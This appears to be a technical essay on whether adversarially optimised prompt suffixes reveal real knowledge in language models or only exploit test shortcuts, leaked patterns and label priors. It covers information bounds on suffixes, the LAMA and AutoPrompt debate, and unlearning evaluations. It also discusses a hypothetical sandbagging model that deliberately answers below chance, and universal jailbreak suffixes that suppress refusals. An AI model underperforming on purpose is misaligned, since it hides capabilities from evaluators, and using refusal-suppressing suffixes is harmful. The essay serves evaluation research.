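The best-known habit is to pick the longest option. *Deep Ignorance* reports that this rule scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of knowledge related to biological weapons. A suffix that made an ignorant model follow the rule would raise its score from about 25% to 46%. That gain of 21 points is almost as large as the 24-point gain that Łucki and colleagues measured on an unlearned model. The rule would work just as well if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters and the questions were entirely new, because it depends only on the length of the options.

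Some evidence suggests that models use shortcuts of this kind. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that gemma-2b-it, a small model, tended to choose "All of the above" on WMDP-Bio, even when the researchers moved it to the first position. That answer is usually right when it appears. The same model got 172 questions right in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of them, it also chose the right answer in all 24 orders with the question removed, so getting a question right in every order may not show knowledge.

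*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at which questions account for the gain when an attack raises an unlearned model's score. On a cybersecurity test, the right answer was the longest option on 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose (52%), compared with 1 of the other 7 (14%). With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance.

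*Deep Ignorance* reports a better controlled result for the models that learned biology from filtered data. The researchers optimised a fixed change to the models' internal activations to produce right answers across many questions. The change worked surprisingly well with lettered options, but not in the cloze format, where the model never sees the options together. If it had brought out real knowledge of biology, the cloze scores should have risen as well. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general heuristics for multiple-choice questions. A suffix need not have the same effect, because changing activations gives an optimiser more freedom than choosing a string of tokens.

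A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be inferring the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) therefore argues that a high score from the options alone doesn't prove that the test or the model is flawed. Inferring a missing question takes skill, though often not the skill the test is meant to measure.

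Simple rules do poorly on the Ukrainian exam. Picking the longest option scores 27.8%, and searching Ukraine's legislation for the wording of each option scores 12.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, scored 38.3% from the options alone. Ovcharov concludes that it recognised which option sounded like real law. That requires some knowledge of law, so a suffix that encouraged a model to answer this way would draw on stored knowledge without showing that the model could answer the questions. Stronger models have more of this knowledge. After Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku guessed correctly too often, GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining ones right from the options alone.

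A suffix could also lead a model to use such shortcuts by making it reason for longer. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) found that large models did considerably better on multiple-choice questions than on the same questions in free text if they could reason after seeing the options. When they had to finish reasoning before the options appeared, the multiple-choice score remained a good indicator of their performance. So if a suffix leads a model to write out its reasoning and the score rises, the gain may come from reasoning about the subject or about the options.

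### Disruption of a model that avoids right answers

Now suppose the model knows the answers but avoids them, as a sandbagging model might, and gets 7 of the 100 questions right. Guessing would produce a score this low only about three times in a million, so the low score is strong evidence that the model can tell right options from wrong ones.

An evaluator then adds a suffix that makes the model's choices random. The score rises to 25%, which is what a model with no knowledge would get, so the 18-point gain is not evidence of recovered ability. If the suffix makes the choices random on only a fraction $d$ of the questions, the expected score is $7 + 18d$ per cent, which never exceeds 25%. Any string that disrupts the model enough will produce this gain, even if it is unrelated to the subject.

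The test itself can also cause scores below chance. When Ovcharov tried rewriting the wrong options so that models could no longer recognise the right one, the score with the question removed fell to 16.8%, presumably because the new wrong options were more attractive than the right ones. Choosing at random would have raised that score by eight points without revealing any hidden capability.

### What universality and balanced labels rule out

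| Route for gains without knowledge | With one suffix for all questions? | With balanced labels? | On held-out questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix fitted to a single question | No | Yes | No |
| Push towards one label | Yes | Only up to 25% | Yes |
| Leakage | Yes, within limits | Yes | Only if answers or clues recur |
| Regularities in training questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test-taking shortcuts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
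| Disruption of avoidance | Yes | Only up to 25% | Yes |

The percentages apply to questions with four options. Using one suffix for every question rules out only suffixes fitted to single questions, and balancing the labels keeps two of the other routes from lifting a score above chance. An evaluator who has done both and sees a rise from 25% to 46% can dismiss the explanation that the suffix makes the model always answer A. The model might still be choosing the longest option or following a subtler pattern that the search found. Testing on held-out questions doesn't rule out these explanations, because such patterns also hold on new questions from the same source.

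### When the suffix removes an obstacle

Some suffixes carry no information about the answers and only remove something that kept the model from giving them. A model that refuses 40 of the 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right scores 30%. With a suffix that ends the refusals, it answers all 100. If it guesses on the 40 it used to refuse, it gets about 10 of them right and scores about 40%. If it does as well on those 40 as on the rest, it gets 20 right and scores 50%. The first ten points of that increase are evidence only that the model now answers. Knowledge is a good candidate explanation for the other ten, provided that the suffix did not also activate a shortcut.

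Gains from a better format work the same way. In one of Ovcharov's trials, which hid the questions from the model, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no readable letter on 27 of 199 questions. If an evaluator marks such replies wrong, a suffix that made the model always end with a letter would add about seven right answers by luck, or 3.4 percentage points. Option-probability scoring removes most gains of both kinds.

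Pushing a model towards or away from one label can also reveal knowledge that its label prior was hiding. Suppose a model scores each answer letter by adding 1 for the right letter and 2 for A on every question. It always answers A and gets 25% on a balanced four-option test. A suffix that removes the extra 2 from A raises the model's accuracy to 100%. The suffix changes A's score by the same amount on every question, so the information about which answer is right must come from the model, and the whole gain is elicitation. The 25% limit for a push towards one label doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the model's choice does not depend on the question.

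### Forcing an output or switching off refusal

Researchers disagree about how suffixes stop a model from refusing. The training target is usually a fixed opening, which suggests that the suffix forces the model to write those words. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, propose instead that some suffixes switch off the model's general tendency to refuse. In an earlier workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, they contrast this with forcing the model to repeat a target string.

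Their evidence comes from 50 suffixes, each made for a different request and tested on all 50 requests. On Llama-2, suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. If a suffix only forced the opening of one particular reply, it should not work on other requests more often than suffixes usually work on the requests they were made for.

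The comparison favours the best suffix because the researchers picked it using the same requests on which they scored it. They also attribute the pattern to searches that end far from the best possible solution, repeated runs that produce suffixes of very different strength, and some requests that tend to yield better suffixes than others. When they made weakening refusal an explicit aim of the search, the success rate on Llama-3 rose from 2% to 58% for suffixes tested on the requests they were optimised on. This shows that weakening refusal is an effective way to make a model comply, but it is less clear that ordinary suffixes, which have no such aim, work the same way.

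Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful suffixes crowd out the request at the last tokens before the reply. This seems more like forcing an answer than suppressing refusal, but the two are compatible, since a suffix could suppress the tendency to refuse by dominating those positions. Their test with a supplied opening also counts against the view that suffixes only force the first words.

When measuring ability, the difference between a suffix that forces the first token and one that only switches off refusal matters most if the answer is a single letter. The first kind then forces the whole answer, while the second does not determine which letter the model outputs.

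## How much of an answer key can a suffix carry?

A search that uses the correct answers can encode some of them in the suffix, but the suffix's length and the vocabulary size limit how many. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^K$ suffixes of $K$ tokens, so a suffix conveys at most $K \log_2 V$ bits. If $V$ is 32,000, that is about 15 bits per token, or about 299 bits for 20 tokens. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits when all four letters are equally likely, so a 20-token suffix can encode at most about 150 answers. Quadrupling the vocabulary would raise that limit only to about 170.

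A model fills in one answer sheet for each suffix, so it can't produce more answer sheets than there are suffixes. For 150 four-choice questions, there are $4^{150} = 2^{300}$ answer keys, slightly more than the number of suffixes. For 1,000 questions, there are $2^{2000}$ keys, and the suffixes together can produce at most one in $2^{1700}$ of them.

### Why a model may be unable to read the message

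A model would need a very unusual skill to use all 299 bits. Someone could write 149 answers as one base-4 number, convert it to base 32,000, and use the resulting twenty digits as the suffix's tokens. To answer a question, the model would have to convert the number back to base 4, recognise the question as, say, number 37 on the list, and read off the 37th digit. Predicting ordinary text does not require this skill.

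Many suffixes also have the same effect. If the $2^{299}$ suffixes lead to only $2^{20}$ different answer sheets on a set of questions, a suffix can carry only 20 bits about the key. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, report that prompting LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn produced 24,426 different completions. Most of a token's 15 bits therefore affected the output, but the output was free text and the prompt contained no question. Small differences between suffixes are much less likely to change an answer chosen from four letters.

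Even if a suffix that encodes 150 answers exists for some model, greedy search may not find it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best token prompt for a set of questions is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### From six training questions to thousands

The answer key for six four-option questions takes 12 bits, less than a single token can hold. There are 4,096 possible keys and 32,000 one-token suffixes. If a model that couldn't answer the questions guessed independently at random with each suffix, the chance that at least one suffix got all six right would be 99.96%. In practice, the answers vary less from suffix to suffix than independent guesses would, but the search can choose twenty tokens instead of one. A perfect score on six training questions is therefore very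 weak evidence of knowledge.

With more questions than the suffix can encode, the score falls gradually. The chance that blind guessing gets a fraction $a$ of $n$ four-option questions right, for $a$ above 25%, is roughly $2^{-B}$, where

$$B = n\left[a \log_2 (4a) + (1-a)\log_2 \frac{4(1-a)}{3}\right]$$

The best of $2^{299}$ random answer sheets should therefore reach the score at which $B$ is about 299. The table gives this score for an ignorant model and a 20-token suffix.

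| Training questions | Bits available per question | Highest likely training score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 300 | 1.0 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 34% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 28% |

The figure for 1,000 questions is surprisingly high because raising the odds slightly on every question uses the suffix's bits more efficiently than fully specifying a few answers. Storing 150 answers and guessing the rest would give only 36%. A training score of 54% on 1,000 questions takes about 276 bits, so in principle the suffix could produce that score entirely by encoding information about the answers. These figures are upper limits that assume an ideal code and an ideal search, and a real suffix on a real model should fall well short of them.

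A suffix can't store the answers to questions the search didn't use, because the search had no access to those answers. If the model has no relevant knowledge and the new answers are unrelated to those used in the search, the expected score on new questions is 25%, however long the suffix is. A suffix can do better only by using patterns that the old and new questions share, or knowledge the model already has.

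### A bound on the score for new questions

The number of possible suffixes also limits how far a training score can mislead. Let a suffix's true score be its expected score on new questions from the same source. For one suffix chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the training score exceeds the true score by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The search may choose any of $V^K$ suffixes, so the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most $V^K e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a failure probability $p$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

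$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{K \ln V + \ln(1/p)}{2n}}$$

For $K = 20$, $V = 32{,}000$ and $p = 0.05$, the result is about 0.32 with 1,000 training questions and 0.10 with 10,000. A training score of 54% on 1,000 questions therefore guarantees only that the true score is at least 22%, which is worse than guessing. With 10,000 questions the guarantee rises to 44%, but few tests of a single subject have that many questions, and a ten-point margin could still be larger than most of the gains an evaluator wants to measure.

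Held-out questions give a much smaller margin because the suffix is fixed before the model is tested on them, which removes the term $K \ln V$. With 1,000 held-out questions, the margin is about 0.04. It would take about 70,000 training questions to get the same margin. If an evaluator instead picks the best of 1,000 ready-made suffixes, $\ln 1000$ replaces $K \ln V$, and the margin on 1,000 questions is 0.07.

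Researchers have tried to tighten the bound for prompts that look like ordinary language. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) starts from the number of possible prompts for an image classifier, then weights each prompt by its probability under a language model. In the formula above, this roughly means replacing $K \ln V$ with $-\ln P(s)$, where $P(s)$ is the probability of the suffix $s$ under a language model chosen before the search. For a 20-token phrase with an average probability of 1/20 per token, this would lower the margin on 1,000 questions from 0.32 to 0.18. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues that bounds over the whole prompt space can be useless for small datasets, and also uses more informative weights. Neither approach helps much with optimised nonsense suffixes, because a language model gives them very low probability.

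Yu and colleagues derived a bound with larger constants. For the values used here, it gives 1.33 at 1,000 questions, which is no restriction, and 0.42 at 10,000. They also proved that, for a vocabulary of 32,000 and a 20-token prompt, one can construct a model and a source of questions such that, with up to 41 training questions, some prompt will very probably have a success rate at least 95 percentage points higher on the training questions than on questions in general. The number of training questions must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. In the table of random answer sheets, the best sheet at 1,000 questions beats chance by 30 points, close to the 32 that the simple formula allows. A much tighter bound needs some assumption about how the model responds to suffixes.

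### Adversarial compression

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used a similar idea to decide whether a model has memorised a text. They count a text from the training data as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. For a text $y$ and a model $M$, they define the compression ratio as

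$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that produces $y$ and the bars count tokens. A five-token prompt for a 20-token sentence gives a ratio of 4. Such a prompt seems too short to contain the sentence, so the model's weights must supply the rest. To estimate $x^*$, the researchers ran greedy coordinate gradient search repeatedly, shortening the prompt after each success and lengthening it after each failure.

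They tested the criterion on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations and a smaller share of sentences from Wikipedia. The search found no prompt shorter than the text itself for any of 100 random token strings, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained.

The result for random strings is weak evidence about the model. There are so few short prompts that, for any model, at most about one string in $V$ can have a prompt shorter than itself. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a sample of 100 was very unlikely to include such a string. The news articles are a better test, because ordinary prose is predictable and a good language model might compress it without having seen it.

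In principle this could produce false positives. If a model gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 1/8, the sentence takes 60 bits, and four arbitrary tokens can hold 60 bits. A short prompt could therefore pick out a sentence the model had never seen, using only the model's general command of English. The news results suggest that this does not happen in practice, at least with this search. A stricter version would require the prompt to compress the text better than another model that never trained on it. Schwarzschild and colleagues discuss this option, but their experiments use a ratio of 1 as the threshold.

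The criterion also can't distinguish a stored text from a stored rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a chat model asked to count from 1 to 1000 produces a long output from a very short prompt. They set such cases aside because their concern is copyright in creative works. The case is less of a problem for measuring ability, since counting is itself an ability. A failed search is harder to interpret, because it gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt.

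Schwarzschild and colleagues also applied the test to unlearned models. They trained Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. A version of Llama-2 trained to forget Harry Potter kept nearly as much compressible text as the original model.

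The criterion has to apply to the whole answer key, because a one-letter exam answer is a single token and no prompt can be shorter than that. Scoring 70% on 1,000 training questions takes about 643 bits of information. A 20-token suffix can supply at most 299 of them, so at least 344 must come from another source, which could be knowledge of the subject or a test-taking shortcut.

### What a prompt can change in a model

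Counting bits gives no information about which behaviours a prompt can bring about. Petrov and colleagues approached this through the attention layer. They studied prefix-tuning, which adds freely adjustable vectors before the input at every layer and so allows more than a prefix made of tokens. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ of the input without a prefix. If a one-vector prefix $s$ takes a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention, the rest becomes

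$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Every part of the input loses attention in the same proportion, so the prefix can't make the layer attend more to one word of the question relative to another. The layer's output $t_i$ becomes

$$t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix of the model. The prefix therefore pushes the output in a direction, $W_V s$, that is the same for every question. In a deeper model the push can affect attention in later layers, but Petrov and colleagues argue that it still allows much less than changing the weights.

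They tested this on very small models. One had learned only to sort digits in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning reached 0%. Another model had learned four tasks and chose among them at random, and a suitable prefix made it perform the desired one with 90–98% accuracy. In a larger model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix also produced a new combination, sorting and then adding one to each digit, with 93% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached only 1% on an unfamiliar counting task. A small weight update with as many adjustable numbers as a 12-vector prefix reached 92% on that task in a similar model.

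On this evidence, prompts select and combine skills that a model already has. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating a prompt as evidence that a model uses to infer which task it faces. If a model has learned only English and German, a prompt can determine which one it writes, but no prompt will make it write Finnish. Some tasks therefore require changing the weights.

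*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a later paper from Petrov's group, proves that, with suitable fixed weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any function in a very broad class. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, explains how both can be true. The question's tokens attend to different parts of the prefix, which acts somewhat like a table of inputs and outputs. The prefix still can't change how the model distributes attention within the question. The proof uses specially constructed weights, and it is an open question whether models trained on ordinary text have this property.

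A model's success with a prompt doesn't prove that the model had the relevant knowledge, because the prompt may have supplied it. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right prompt. The network has learned nothing, so everything specific to the function is in the prompt. Results in practice have been weaker. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that a randomly initialised GPT-2 with prefix-tuning barely beat the rule of always giving the most common label, and seemed to have learned little beyond that rule.

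These prompts consist of adjustable vectors, which can hold far more than 15 bits each, while token prompts have less room. Petrov and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and one token each for the prompt, input and output, there are $V^V$ ways to match outputs to inputs, but only $V$ prompts. A longer prompt has more room, but Yu and colleagues proved that when a prompt is sufficiently long compared with the query and the answer, the model responds almost identically to all queries with the same length and last token. The required length depends on the model, so the theorem does not show that a 20-token string has this effect.

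Most of this theory is about prefixes. A suffix comes after the question, so the model processes the suffix's tokens with the question already in context, and their effect can vary from one question to another. Petrov and colleagues therefore leave open whether token suffixes can do more than prefixes. They also leave open whether the limits they describe apply to large models at all.

### Eliciting and teaching

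If a small intervention produces a large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already. Donoway and colleagues tried to measure this for fine-tuning (further training of a model's weights) in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

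Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, then defined the amount of useful information that a model takes in during training. Before each training example, they record the loss on its label, $\ell_i$, in bits. After training, they measure the average loss on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$. The excess description length is

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

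Suppose two models each train on 1,000 four-option questions, and their loss on new questions falls from 2 bits per answer to 0.2. The first needs only five examples to recognise the task and has a loss of 0.2 from then on, so its EDL is 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples and has an EDL of about 900 bits. Despite the same final loss, the first pattern suggests *eliciting* an ability and the second suggests *teaching* one. If the labels are random, the loss on new questions stays at 2 bits per answer and the EDL is zero, so a memorised answer key adds nothing to this measure.

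Donoway and colleagues also argue that a single label can settle many bits of uncertainty about which rule a task follows. On average, it can't settle more than the information in the label, which is at most 2 bits with four options, but a surprising label can settle more. If 1,023 of 1,024 possible rules predict A and the answer turns out to be D, that one example settles 10 bits. This helps explain how a model with several relevant skills can improve sharply after very little training.

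*Bits That Count*, the companion experimental study, found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level of performance. Each additional example contributes less than the one before if the model already has the ability, but the contribution per example can rise at first if the model has to put together the parts of a new skill.

Eliciting and teaching differ by degree. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, first teaching a model a related skill turned a teaching task into an eliciting one and cut the information it needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A model can presumably have any amount of such preparation. The information needed also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion parameters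 to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by adjusting 13 numbers totalling 208 bits. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Supervised training, which shows the model the desired outputs, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance.

Those 208 bits are hardly enough to describe school mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. A 20-token suffix can hold more than 208 bits, but the same reasoning applies to a suffix that raises scores on new questions. In that case, the ability may be no more than picking the longest option.

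## Can prompt search learn the answers from its training questions?

A suffix that is too short to store the training answers can still encode patterns that carry over to new questions. Researchers studied this problem in detail between 2019 and 2021, in a dispute about how many facts the language model BERT had stored. BERT is tiny by current standards, but the controls they developed apply to any prompt found by search.

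### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of factual knowledge called LAMA. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. For each relation the researchers wrote one sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a fact as known if the model's most probable word for the blank was correct. BERT suits this test because it was trained to fill in blanks in text using the words on both sides. Later work mostly used the part of LAMA that covers 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each.

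Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings worked better for some relations, so they described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Other researchers then tried to tighten the bound by searching for better prompts, using a separate set of training facts for each relation. With hand-written prompts, BERT gets 31.1% of the facts right. The best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues raised this to 34.1%, and *AutoPrompt* raised it to 42.2%. (This figure is for five-token prompts. The 43.3% that Shin and colleagues reported is for seven-token ones.)

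The highest score, 48.6%, came from OptiPrompt, a method that adjusts the prompt's vectors instead of choosing real tokens. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) introduced it in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* and asked whether its score, or any of the others, was a lower bound on BERT's knowledge.

The lower-bound argument seemed sound because no training fact also appeared in the test. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

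### What the training facts give away

Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption by predicting LAMA's answers from the training facts alone, without a language model. Their simplest method always gives the most common answer for the relation. It scores 17.3%, because some relations are very lopsided: French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native language, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. (The 22.0% that Jiang and colleagues reported for a similar rule is higher because that rule takes the most common answer from the test itself.)

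The second method, naive Bayes, also uses the words in the subject's name. For relation $r$ and a name with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, it picks the answer

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o} \; P(o \mid r)\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(o \mid w_i)$$

with all probabilities estimated from the training facts. This raises the score to 24.6%, about four-fifths of what BERT achieves with hand-written prompts. On the relation "member of", the score rises from 2.2% to 59.6%, apparently because the method learns that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. On "manufacturer" it rises from 8.9% to 62.0%, since Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

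Removing facts with names that give away the answer does not solve the problem. On a version of LAMA from which earlier researchers had removed such facts, always giving the most common answer scores 23.8%, while BERT with hand-written prompts scores 21.8%.

The two relations about capital cities are an exception. Few places share a capital, so the training facts are almost no help, and both simple methods score below 0.5%. The hand-written prompts did best on these relations, with 68.0%, compared with 58.0% for *AutoPrompt* and 59.6% for OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well here and that these are hard for the search to find. The searches improved the overall score only through relations where the training facts can help.

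### Prompts for a model that knows nothing

To test whether a prompt can exploit a pattern in its training facts, Zhong and colleagues searched for prompts on two versions of BERT that could not have known any facts. In one, they randomized all the weights. In the other, they randomized only the token embeddings, so the model kept the rest of its training but had no information about which word was which. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the facts used to train the prompts.

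| Prompt search | Trained BERT | Random embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoPrompt* | 42.2% | 4% | 0% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 20% | 17% |

The figures for the random models are averages of the results for each relation. OptiPrompt's 17% is almost exactly the score for always giving the most common answer, which is mostly what its prompts made the random model do. Some prompts made the model vary its answers. When asked which language a person speaks, for example, it answered English for some people and French for others, and it was right often enough to score higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

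Subtracting 17 from 48.6 doesn't reliably measure what BERT knows. The subtraction could remove too much, because BERT may know many of the facts that a random model gets right by guessing. It could also remove too little, because a random model is harder to steer with a prompt than a trained one. For example, *AutoPrompt* scored zero on the fully random model, even though its prompts clearly learned from the training facts on the trained BERT.

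### "Bishop" for every subject

One of LAMA's relations is the position a person has held. The prompt that *AutoPrompt* found for it makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. BERT scores 27.2% this way, because 27.2% of those people were bishops, compared with 8.0% for the hand-written prompt.

The same happened with several other relations:

| Relation | Usual answer | Hand-written prompt | *AutoPrompt* | Always giving the usual answer |
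|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre | jazz | 0.8% | 55.3% | 55.4% |
| Position played | midfielder | 0.5% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Position held | bishop | 8.0% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Instrument | piano | 7.6% | 23.1% | 22.8% |

The *AutoPrompt* prompt produced the usual answer more than 95% of the time for six relations: these four, employer (IBM) and occupation (politician). The six relations account for about 3.5 of the 11.1 points that *AutoPrompt* gained over hand-written prompts.

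Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring their search from using proper nouns or any word that was an answer in the training facts. But the rule still allowed words that tend to come before the answers. The prompts for the four relations in the table end in "acid", "defensive", "consecrated" and "electric", each of which leads naturally to the usual answer, as in "acid jazz" or "electric piano". This fits a later finding. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied machine-generated prompts on six language models and found that the last token strongly affects what the model writes, and that people can often make sense of that token even when the rest of the prompt looks like nonsense.

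A prompt doesn't have to look strange to have this effect. One prompt from Jiang and colleagues only adds "a" before the blank in the hand-written prompt. With this change, BERT answered "bishop" for 50.9% of the people, up from 9.5%, although only about 27% of them were bishops.

Shin and colleagues acknowledged that their prompts often just made the most common label more probable, and suggested balancing the training data. Their results also hint that the prompts were learning from the training facts. *AutoPrompt* beat the hand-written prompts by 12 points on LAMA, whose facts come from a slightly different distribution than the training facts, and by 19 points on test facts from the training distribution.

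### Easy facts and hard facts

To separate the two sources of improvement, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA's 34,039 facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if at least one of three predictors gets it right, and hard otherwise. The predictors are naive Bayes, a BERT whose embeddings start out random, and a BERT whose weights all start out random. The researchers trained all three on the training facts, adjusting all the weights of the two BERT models instead of just a prompt.

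| Prompts | Score on the 10,546 easy facts | Score on the 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| *AutoPrompt* | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

*AutoPrompt* gains 26.7 points over hand-written prompts on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones. If we weight the two gains by the number of facts in each group, more than four-fifths of the improvement comes from facts that the training data could have supplied. That share is approximate because the percentages are averages over relations. The evidence for additional knowledge in BERT therefore comes mostly from the 2.4-point gain on hard facts, rather than the 11.1-point headline gain.

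By contrast, the same calculation attributes about two-thirds of OptiPrompt's further improvement over *AutoPrompt* to hard facts. OptiPrompt gains 7.4 points on the easy facts and 6.3 on the hard ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that it is better both at learning from the training facts and at eliciting facts stored in BERT. For instance, it gets BERT to answer that the politician William Lyon Mackenzie King worked in Ottawa. The *AutoPrompt* prompt produces Montreal, and the one from Jiang and colleagues produces London, the most common answer in the training facts.

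Some of the gain on hard facts comes from making the question clearer. The hand-written prompt for citizenship reads "[person] is ___ citizen", which invites an adjective such as "Danish", while the test requires the name of a country. That prompt scores 0%, whereas with *AutoPrompt*, BERT gets 43.1% of the hard facts about citizenship right. This relation contributes about 1 of the 2.4 points *AutoPrompt* gained on hard facts. It is a good example of elicitation because BERT could already connect many people with their countries, and the new prompt made it answer in the right form.

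On other relations, the search made BERT worse at using what it knew. *AutoPrompt* raised the total score on musical instruments from 7.6% to 23.1%, but the score on the hard facts fell from 7.5% to 0.8%. With the hand-written prompt, BERT had correctly named some people's instruments other than the piano. With the new prompt, it got nearly all of those wrong because it answered "piano" instead. An evaluator who looked only at the total score would have concluded that BERT knew three times as much about the subject.

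Neither part of the test gives a clean measurement. BERT gets 41.5% of the easy facts right with hand-written prompts, which were not fitted to the training facts, so it may know many of them. Zhong and colleagues warn that some method they did not try might still predict a hard fact from the training facts. They also can't tell whether BERT reached a particular answer by giving the usual answer for the relation, using a clue in the name, or knowing the fact, because all three can lead to the same word.

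### When the usual answers stop being usual

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a new test set of about 70,000 facts. It covers the same 41 relations, but within each relation every answer is right equally often. A model that answers from knowledge should therefore spread its answers just as evenly. The table gives the results for a larger version of BERT with hand-written prompts.

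| | LAMA | Evenly spread test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by the model's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Score | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The distribution of the model's answers was much the same on the new test as on the old one, with a correlation above 0.8 for more than half of the relations. On the new test, its five most frequent answers for each relation made up more than half of its replies, although they could be right on at most 7.8% of the questions.

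To find out where the preference came from, Cao and colleagues removed the subject from each question, leaving sentences like "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the model's probabilities for the second blank correlated above 0.6 with its answers to the full questions. The sentence around the blank therefore strongly influenced the answer, whoever the question was about. This is another case of the label prior, which here depends on the wording of the prompt.

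A search for a higher score can then succeed by finding a wording whose prior happens to match the test answers. Cao and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the answers each type of prompt favours without a subject with the right answers in LAMA. As the divergence fell from 12.27 for the hand-written prompts to 10.40 for those of Jiang and colleagues and 10.27 for *AutoPrompt*, the scores rose from 30.4% to 39.5% and 40.4%. Three averages are weak evidence for a general rule, but some individual cases are striking. For the place where someone worked, the prompt "[person] used to work in ___" scored 11.0%, while "[person] was born in ___", which asks a different question, scored 40.3%.

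Cao and colleagues conclude that earlier scores mainly measured how well the prompts fitted the dataset. Their evidence supports this for much of the score, but not all of it. On the evenly spread test, a model that always gave the same answer for each relation would get at most about 1.7% right, and BERT got 16.5%. Some of the drop from 30.4% may also be due to the choice of new facts. They come from a random sample of Wikidata, a large public database, and BERT's training text may have included less about their subjects.

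The researchers also tried putting ten solved examples in front of each question, which raised the score on LAMA from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples mainly taught the model what type of answer to give, such as a city or a religion. Among candidates of the right type, the right answer moved up on 33% of the questions and down on 31%, so the examples did little to help the model choose between cities, for instance.

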